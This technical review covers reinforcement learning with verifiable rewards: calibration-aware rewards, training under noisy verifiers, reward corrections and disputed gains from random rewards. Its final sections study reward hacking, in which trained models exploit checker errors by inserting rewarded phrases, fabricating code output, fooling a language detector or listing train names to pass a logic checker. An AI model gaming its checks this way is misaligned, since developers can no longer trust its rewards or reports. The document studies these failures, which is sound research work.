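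*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, which rarely abstained beforehand, with a reward that favours admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% of those in GPQA. It mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. A moderate KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, helped it keep answering the questions it already got right.

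### One reward for accuracy and honest confidence

Instead of forcing a choice between answering and abstaining, a developer can ask the policy to answer every question and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Users can then set their own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

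$$R = z - (q-z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big] = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(p-q)^2$$

The last form shows both incentives. For any answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, because any other value lowers the expected reward by (p − q)². When q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

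| Chance of being correct | Honest, q = p | Always certain, q = 1 | No confidence, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0 |

When a model outputs a confidence of 1, its reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. When it outputs 0, it receives the same reward as for abstaining under a fixed penalty.

Without the correctness term, a policy that reports its true probability p of being correct would have an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0 and p = 1. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would then get the same reward as a correct answer with a confidence of 1. With the correctness term included and the squared error given a weight of w, the expected reward is p − w·p(1 − p). This rises over the whole range of p only when w is at most 1, and RLCR uses w = 1.

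Subtracting the squared error of the model's stated confidence from a 0/1 correctness reward weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. If the stated confidence matches the success rate p, the expected reward is p², which has slope 2p. A small increase in p therefore raises the expected reward by 0.1 times that increase at p = 0.05 and by 1.9 times at p = 0.95. Under a 0/1 reward alone, the multiplier is 1 at both. Halving the weight of the squared error would raise the multiplier at p = 0.05 to 0.55, and the model would still maximize its expected reward by stating a confidence of p.

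The logarithmic score is another common way to reward honest probabilities. It adds log q to the reward for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With honest confidence and a reward of λ for being correct, the expected total is

$$\lambda p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

For λ = 1, the expected reward is 0 at p = 0 and −0.19 at p = 0.5. A policy with an even chance of being right would therefore get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The same holds for every p between 0 and about 0.65.

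Raising λ shrinks the problem but doesn't remove it. The slope of the expected total is λ + log(p/(1 − p)), and the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as p approaches 0, so the slope is negative for small enough p, however large λ is. With the Brier score, the penalty for a correct answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is always enough to offset it. Damani and colleagues prove that any scoring rule with such a bound works if the reward for correctness is at least as large as the bound.

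### Confidence after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about several paragraphs, adapted from the HotpotQA dataset. Two-thirds of the training questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so low confidence was often justified. The training used GRPO without the division or a KL penalty. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten confidence ranges. The last two columns are averages over six other tests of facts, mathematics and reasoning.

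| Model | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| 0/1 reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests, 0/1 training made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the error. The remaining error of 0.21 is large, and the model often gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

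A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.6 has an error of 0. A better test of this distinction is how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 by chance. After mathematics training, RLCR scored 0.67 on this measure and a separately trained classifier scored 0.78, although both had a calibration error of 0.10.

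Damani and colleagues also prompted the 0/1-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. This reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without such an analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to responses that contain several answers. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of their confidences. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be right, Qwen3-8B's coverage of the correct diagnoses was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. It also used about a third as many tokens. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55%. On MBPP, the first program was correct 48% of the time, up from 27%.

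Other researchers have had less success with the original reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several lightly tuned GRPO runs with Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. In the longest run (437 steps), the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. The policy can learn only from confidence values it already samples, so if it never writes 0.7, training cannot reinforce 0.7. The differences in reward between the values it does write may also be too small to detect. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 70% of the time and states a confidence of either 0.90 or 0.95. The lower figure earns only 0.0225 more on average. At a confidence of 0.90, however, a correct answer earns 0.99 and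 a wrong one −0.81, a gap 80 times as large, so random variation in whether the answer is correct hides most of the signal about confidence.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after RLCR training, stated confidences on programming problems clustered around the same few values for correct and incorrect answers. The paper's alternative, CREDO, computes the model's confidence in a differentiable form instead of sampling it as text. Training can then reduce the calibration error directly by gradient instead of through the reward. In the paper's tests on mathematics and programming, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared.

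## How much random error in the reward can training absorb?

A verifier that makes mistakes is still useful as long as it accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones. Its effect on training is easiest to calculate when the mistakes are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct, not on its wording, its format or the prompt. Real verifiers rarely behave like this, but the random case shows how much damage the error rate does by itself.

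### What is left of the signal

Let f₊ be the false-positive rate and f₋ the false-negative rate. A correct attempt then earns 1 − f₋ on average and a wrong one earns f₊. The difference is Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - f_- - f_+$$

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often. It is negative if the verifier prefers wrong attempts. With success probability p, the average reward q and its gradient are

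$$q = f_+ + J\,p, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, q = J\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

The average update therefore points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier, but it shrinks by the factor J. This holds for the plain policy gradient, RLOO and Dr. GRPO. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, so in a large group the average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by

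$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (f₊) and rejects 30% of correct ones (f₋), and the policy answers correctly 20% of the time (p = 0.2). Then J = 1 − f₊ − f₋ = 0.6, the mean reward q is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22, and the reward's standard deviation is 0.414. The gap between the mean rewards for correct and wrong answers, divided by that standard deviation, is 0.6/0.414 = 1.45, compared with 1/0.4 = 2.5 for a perfect verifier. With this noise, training would need about three times as many attempts to estimate the update direction equally well.

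Under GRPO, two verifiers with the same J can give different gaps.

| Verifier | J | Gap at p = 0.2 | Gap at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 40% false negatives only | 0.6 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| 10% false positives, 30% false negatives | 0.6 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| 40% false positives only | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.85 |

On hard prompts, false positives do more damage than false negatives. If only 20% of attempts are correct (p = 0.2), a 40% false-positive rate means that most accepted attempts are wrong. On easy prompts, false negatives do more damage because they outnumber the attempts that are actually wrong.

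### Slower, neutral or reversed learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this calculation to a whole training run. They treat each prompt as a choice between a few ways of reasoning, some correct and some wrong, and follow how GRPO shifts probability between them. Their p is the probability of a wrong answer. Written for the success probability instead, and for one correct and one wrong option, their equation is

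$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above 0, p rises towards 1. If J is 0, p drifts without a trend, and if J is negative, p falls towards 0. Random errors with a positive J change only how long learning takes, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

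The factor p²(1 − p)² makes progress slow when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds. False negatives slow the last stage further, so that the share of wrong attempts eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t². This happens because some correct attempts keep getting a 0, so the standard deviation of the rewards no longer shrinks as the policy improves, and dividing by it, as GRPO does, no longer magnifies the effect of the few remaining wrong attempts.

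The prediction assumes very small steps and no KL penalty. With a penalty, noise also lowers the success probability at which training settles. Random errors reduce the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect answers from 1 to J. Without GRPO's division, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(gap/β). For p = 0.2 and β = 1, the optimal success probability falls from 0.40 with a perfect verifier to 0.31 with J = 0.6. For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the noisy run settles at a strictly lower success probability than the clean one, but still above the reference model's.

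This effect should be negligible with a β as small as the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, because the multiplier at J = 0.6 is still about 3 million.

### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped unit-test verdicts and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

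| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes with the sign of J, as predicted. The runs with J = 0.3 had made only 23% to 40% of the clean run's gain when training stopped, so the table does not show that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. Rad and colleagues leave open what final accuracy longer runs would reach.

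In the last row, accuracy fell almost to zero, although the theory suggests that a J of −0.1 should move the policy slowly. Rad and colleagues think overlong responses may be partly responsible. The training program gives truncated responses a 0, so if the policy starts writing longer responses, false negatives increase and J falls further.

False negatives did less damage than false positives at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this with the late-stage rates, but those rates favour the verifier with only false positives, which did worse. The early stage explains the result better. At a success rate of 13%, the large-group gap is 1.55 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. In groups of eight, the difference in the average update shrinks to about 25%, because the verifier with only false negatives rejects 70% of correct attempts, so 73%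 of its groups have no accepted attempt and produce no update.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, added both kinds of error to the reward and varied the number of attempts per prompt. The loss in accuracy persisted even with many more attempts. This is only partial evidence against the prediction, which concerns the length of training, because extra attempts make each update less noisy but do not replace additional updates.

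### Wrong rewards for 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much greater tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems, with four attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They swapped rewards of 0 and 1 for all four attempts on a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40% of questions swapped (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Training failed at 50% (J = 0).

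A second experiment makes this tolerance less impressive. Lv and colleagues collected 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", and gave a reward of 0.025 for each appearance without checking the answer. Accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 70.2%, before the responses grew so long that many hit the length limit. Clean rewards peaked 5.6 points higher, so most of their gain required no information about correctness. The run with 40% of rewards swapped peaked only 1.8 points above the phrase reward. These are single peak scores, so the exact differences are uncertain.

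How much error training tolerates also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had swapped rewards, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Flipping whole groups or single attempts

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied how errors are distributed within a group. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, using a group of 16 attempts at each problem and no KL penalty. The reward was the pass rate on three unit tests, or −0.25 if the response contained no code block.

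In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results of a group with probability f and made a new random choice each time the problem came up. Inversion turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses every advantage A but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If every response contains a code block, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A - fA = (1-2f)A = J A$$

The table gives each run's best score, averaged over three to six runs. The score is the average reward from the correct tests on 90 validation problems. The untrained model scored 0.487.

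| Groups inverted | J | Best score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.900 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

At error rates up to 20%, the losses are too small to distinguish from chance, though the intervals don't rule out a loss of two points or more. At 40%, the chance of passing all three tests on the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, while the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes (pass@16) stayed at 89.4%. The model improved even at 50% because Plesner and colleagues never inverted the format penalty, so the model could still learn to write a code block.

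Flipping the rewards of single attempts did more harm than flipping those of whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 with independent errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors. For a second model, GLM4 9B, the scores were 0.866 and 0.900. Some of these figures come from one or two runs, but GRPO's division is a good reason to expect the difference.

If all 16 attempts in a group are wrong, inverting the whole group's rewards turns 16 zeros into 16 ones. The rewards are still equal, so every advantage is still zero. If each reward is instead flipped independently with 10% probability, such a group has an 81% chance of containing at least one false 1. A single false 1 gets an advantage of +3.87, so GRPO makes a full-sized update from noise alone. Lv and colleagues had argued the opposite, that errors in single attempts make rewards sparse but have little effect on the final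 result. They used PPO, which does not divide by the spread of rewards within a group.

Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, but their design cannot show which error is worse. For each group of attempts, the program decided at random whether to turn all passes into failures and, separately, whether to turn all failures into passes. The advantages reverse if both changes happen, but if only one does, every attempt gets the same reward and the advantages are all zero. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome.

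### Larger losses with independent errors

El Mansouri and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO and a KL penalty, flipped the rewards of individual attempts, and found drops of 0.2 to 30.7 points. The "corrected" columns show the effect of adjusting the rewards for the known error rates.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.7, corrected | J = 0.3 | J = 0.3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
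| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

J alone does not determine how much accuracy a model loses. At J = 0.3, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost almost none, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more than half. Part of the drop may come from the training setup, which left out PPO's clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping raised a noisy run's score by about 6 points in a short test.

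### Wrong answers in the key

*Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies a different error, replacing reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tends to give. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Training also lowered pass@k below the untrained model's level for every k above 1.

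Earlier work found that training on references that were supposedly all wrong caused a loss of only about 5%. An account published by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) attributes this small loss to correct answers left in the "wrong" data. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the labels Zhu and Kang first built from a model's supposedly wrong answers were actually correct.

A wrong reference answer can make J negative on its own prompt. Suppose a policy gives the right answer in 40% of attempts, one particular wrong answer in 30% and other wrong answers in the remaining 30%. If that particular wrong answer is the reference, the checker rejects every correct attempt and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5. A reference that the policy never produces would do less harm, because every attempt would score 0 and the group would provide no training signal.

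### Why the losses differ so much

Random flips in the reward average out if they are redrawn at each visit and the policy meets the same problem often enough. Plesner and colleagues used 48 problems per step, so in 260 steps the policy met each of its 374 problems about 33 times. At J = 0.4, it lost only 5% of the improvement that clean rewards brought. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, the policy met each problem only twice and lost at least 60% of the improvement at J = 0.3. The tasks also differed, and part of the improvement on MBPP came from learning to end a response with a code block.

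The error from a wrong reference answer does not average out, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up in training. Zhang makes the same point about weak unit tests, which accept the same wrong program each time.

The KL penalty and the training budget help explain the large losses that El Mansouri and colleagues found. With a fixed number of passes through the data, training ends before a slower run can catch up. The penalty also holds the policy back just as strongly when the reward signal is weaker. At small values of β, the penalty should lower the best achievable result only slightly, so the limited budget probably matters more. Neither factor explains why the Llama and Qwen models in the same study differed so much.

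Other results do not fit the random-error model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than when it started. If half of the attempts are correct, 81% accuracy gives a J of 0.62, and random errors would only slow learning. Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they used a 4-billion-parameter model as a judge to predict test results. The judge's reward kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the peak was 0.871. A policy that learns to trigger its judge's errors could produce this pattern.

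### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows f₊ and f₋, a simple formula removes the bias from the reward r:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f_+}{J}$$

With f₊ at 10% and f₋ at 30%, an accepted attempt gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. Correct attempts then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong ones average 0. Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues call this the backward correction in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula. Dividing by J makes the corrected rewards very noisy when J is small.

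The formula does not identify which accepted attempts are wrong. If the developer uses the same two error rates for every prompt, subtracting the group mean removes f₊ and leaves the ordinary Dr. GRPO advantage divided by J. Adam largely cancels this constant factor, so the correction mainly weakens the KL penalty. At J = 0.7, it is like lowering β by 30%. This may be why the corrected 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 71.0%, over five points more than with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction acts as regularisation. A run with clean rewards and a smaller β would help separate the two explanations.

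GRPO cancels the correction, as it does any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation that GRPO divides by with an estimate of its value under perfect rewards. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that random flips would add. The estimate is unreliable in small groups. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, a group of eight with one accepted attempt gives a negative variance, and the program has to substitute a small positive number.

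El Mansouri and colleagues also applied the correction to two real reward models, using the error rates they had measured on GSM8K. The correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points under Dr. GRPO. The table shows their results with GRPO and Qwen3-0.6B.

| Reward model | No correction | Reward formula only | Formula and new standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
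| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues' algebra shows that GRPO cancels the reward formula, so the first two columns describe the same algorithm. The 3.7-point difference between them in the top row is therefore probably chance variation between runs, although the paper concludes from the middle column that the formula is not enough by itself and can even hurt. That difference is also larger than the 2.7-point gain in the last column.

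Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers the rules rejected, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. Cai and colleagues found that this version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. When false negatives depended on the answer's format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the corrections by Cai and colleagues improved on a rule-based reward by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

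Both corrections assume that the chance of a reward error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, even with the true error rates. An average error rate doesn't identify which prompts have a wrong reference, so the updates on those prompts still point in the wrong direction after the correction.

Errors that cluster within groups cause a related problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin in which the failures of a rule-based checker had a correlation of 0.53 across the eight attempts in a group, though they caution that differences in difficulty between prompts may account for part of this. A checker that rejects one correct answer because of its notation will often reject the others too. If a 10% false-negative rate comes entirely from a tenth of the prompts, on which the checker rejects every answer, the reward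 formula strengthens the updates on the other prompts by 11%, but the rejected groups still produce none. Rechecking rejected answers, as TinyV does, can recover these groups.

### When random rewards seem to work

If the reward is random, J is 0 and the policy should not improve. But *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi, who review the dispute that followed, note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gain was also much smaller on AIME 2025.

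*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to the clipping that GRPO takes from PPO, because the upper limit has no effect on tokens that are already very likely. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards can therefore favour what the model already does most often. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this includes reasoning in code, which works well on mathematics problems.

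Another explanation for the gains from random rewards is contamination. The model may have seen the test problems during its original training, and training with random rewards could then have helped it recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

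*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes the first explanation. It calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. It also finds that random rewards improve models outside the Qwen family, and it attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. The three studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

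The dispute also affects how far the noise experiments apply to other models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If Qwen models can improve without any information about correctness, a small loss under noisy rewards may reflect the model more than the verifier. Training the same model on purely random rewards would show how much of its improvement depends on the verifier.

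## When does a model learn to satisfy the verifier instead of the task?

A policy cannot learn to cause random errors, because nothing it writes affects when they occur. But many real errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on the prompt or the content of the attempt and not only on whether the attempt is correct. For example, a checker may accept any number within 10% of the right one, or a judge may favour a certain phrase. A policy can exploit a systematic false positive if it can produce the wrongly accepted kind of answer often enough for training to reinforce it. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

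A verifier's average error rate does not show whether a policy can learn to exploit it. Suppose two verifiers each accept 5% of a policy's wrong answers before training. One accepts wrong answers at random, and the other accepts those that contain a particular phrase. If neither rejects any correct answers, both have a Youden's index J of 0.95. After training, the random verifier still accepts 5% of wrong answers, but the phrase-matching one accepts all of them if the policy has learned to use the phrase every time.

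### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added both kinds of error to a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute these sums exactly, the researchers could track the oracle reward, the score a perfect verifier would give, alongside the training reward. They trained the base models Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. They set the difficulty so that both models started with a success rate of about 20% and reached about 90% when trained with an error-free checker.

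They distinguish four training outcomes. Training is ideal if the verifier makes almost no errors. It is delayed if the oracle reward rises more slowly than in the ideal run but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, the oracle reward levels off well below the ideal run. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often to nearly zero. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Outcome | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@16 | OLMo, pass@1 | OLMo, pass@16 |
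|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | – | 20.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% | 75.8% |
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delayed | 82.2% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | Delayed | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delayed | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
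| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% |

Calling some of these runs "delayed" understates the gap. When the checker randomly rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

Systematic false negatives did little harm, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost every correct answer failed at first. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to mislead the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. But if a checker rejects every answer to a class of problems, the model cannot avoid the rejection and learns nothing from those problems.

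With the 10% tolerance, by contrast, the checker was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, because the policy had learned to get close to the correct ones. Almost every attempt then earned 1, so most groups had identical rewards and gave no training signal, and progress stopped. OLMo's pass@16 ended below the untrained model's. Part of Qwen's apparent gain may also come from its sampling becoming less random, since the untrained model already reached 53.3% when sampled at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens.

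Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with three random seeds, with Dr. GRPO and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The starting model made more difference. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python", so it was unaffected by that error. But it collapsed when the verifier accepted nearly correct numbers, an error that had only stalled the base models. This happened at every tolerance they tried except the smallest, one part in 10,000.

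### Why one rewarded word stalls training and another ruins it

Rewarding a word also changed the rest of the models' answers. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, but when it was "python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output, so training reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's conditional advantage, the average advantage that attempts containing the pattern would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if these attempts are correct more often than other attempts at the same problems.

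They then selected 51 three-word phrases that OLMo already used at a frequency of 5% to 15%. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a checker that accepted any attempt containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the main pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
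| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau even when they were less common, because reinforcing correct attempts also reinforced the phrase. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had nearly the same conditional advantage, but training against "let me verify" worked almost normally, while training against "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering.

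Competition between learning to solve the task and learning to use the rewarded phrase would explain this. If the frequencies are shares of attempts, "reason step by" appears in about 42% of groups of four attempts and "let me verify" in about 22%. An attempt with the rewarded phrase earns 0.8 more on average than one without it when the success rate is 20%, but only 0.1 more when the rate is 90%. A less common phrase may therefore lose most of its reward advantage before training has reinforced it much. The experiment does not cover rare phrases, and a time limit ended 18 of the 51 runs before the planned 300 steps.

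An error that the checker makes only some of the time is also harder to exploit. When the checker accepted "python" attempts half of the time, the models did not adopt the habit. When it accepted them 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. This makes sense because an attempt with made-up output earns 0.8 on average, so a model that can solve more than 80% of the problems earns more by solving them.

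### A smaller error region that did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range. It made fewer errors at the start of training than the checker with a symmetric range, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a policy's answers scatter by up to 5 around the number it aims for. If the checker accepts everything from 90 to 110, aiming for 100 always earns the full reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy away from 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 100 fails about half the time, while aiming for 105 always succeeds, so the checker trains the policy to overestimate. This second checker accepts fewer wrong answers than the first, so counting errors before training would wrongly rank it as the better one.

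### How accepted errors can take over while the reward rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this process for a verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let a be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts and w the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The true success probability is then p = a(1 − w), and over training time it changes by

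$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (1-w)\frac{da}{dt} - a\,\frac{dw}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from more accepted attempts, and the second is the loss from a larger share of wrong answers among them. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the share of accepted attempts that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by 30 percentage points but true success falls from 45% to 40%.

For the plain policy gradient with very small steps, they also derive when w grows. Let s_W, s_C and s_R be the gradients of the log-probability of giving an accepted wrong answer, a correct answer and a rejected answer. The wrong share grows exactly when

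$$(s_W - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R) + w\,\lVert s_W - s_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second is never negative and, for fixed gradients, increases with w, so accepted errors can speed up their own growth. In a small simulation, reward and true success both improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, true success rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. This agrees with the finding that a harmful behaviour does more damage if it is already common.

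### A logic checker that tests only the labels

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, observed the same failure without planting an error. Their task describes several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A correct rule can be written in many ways, so the usual checker tests only whether the answer labels every train correctly. A list of the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it is useless for classifying a new train.

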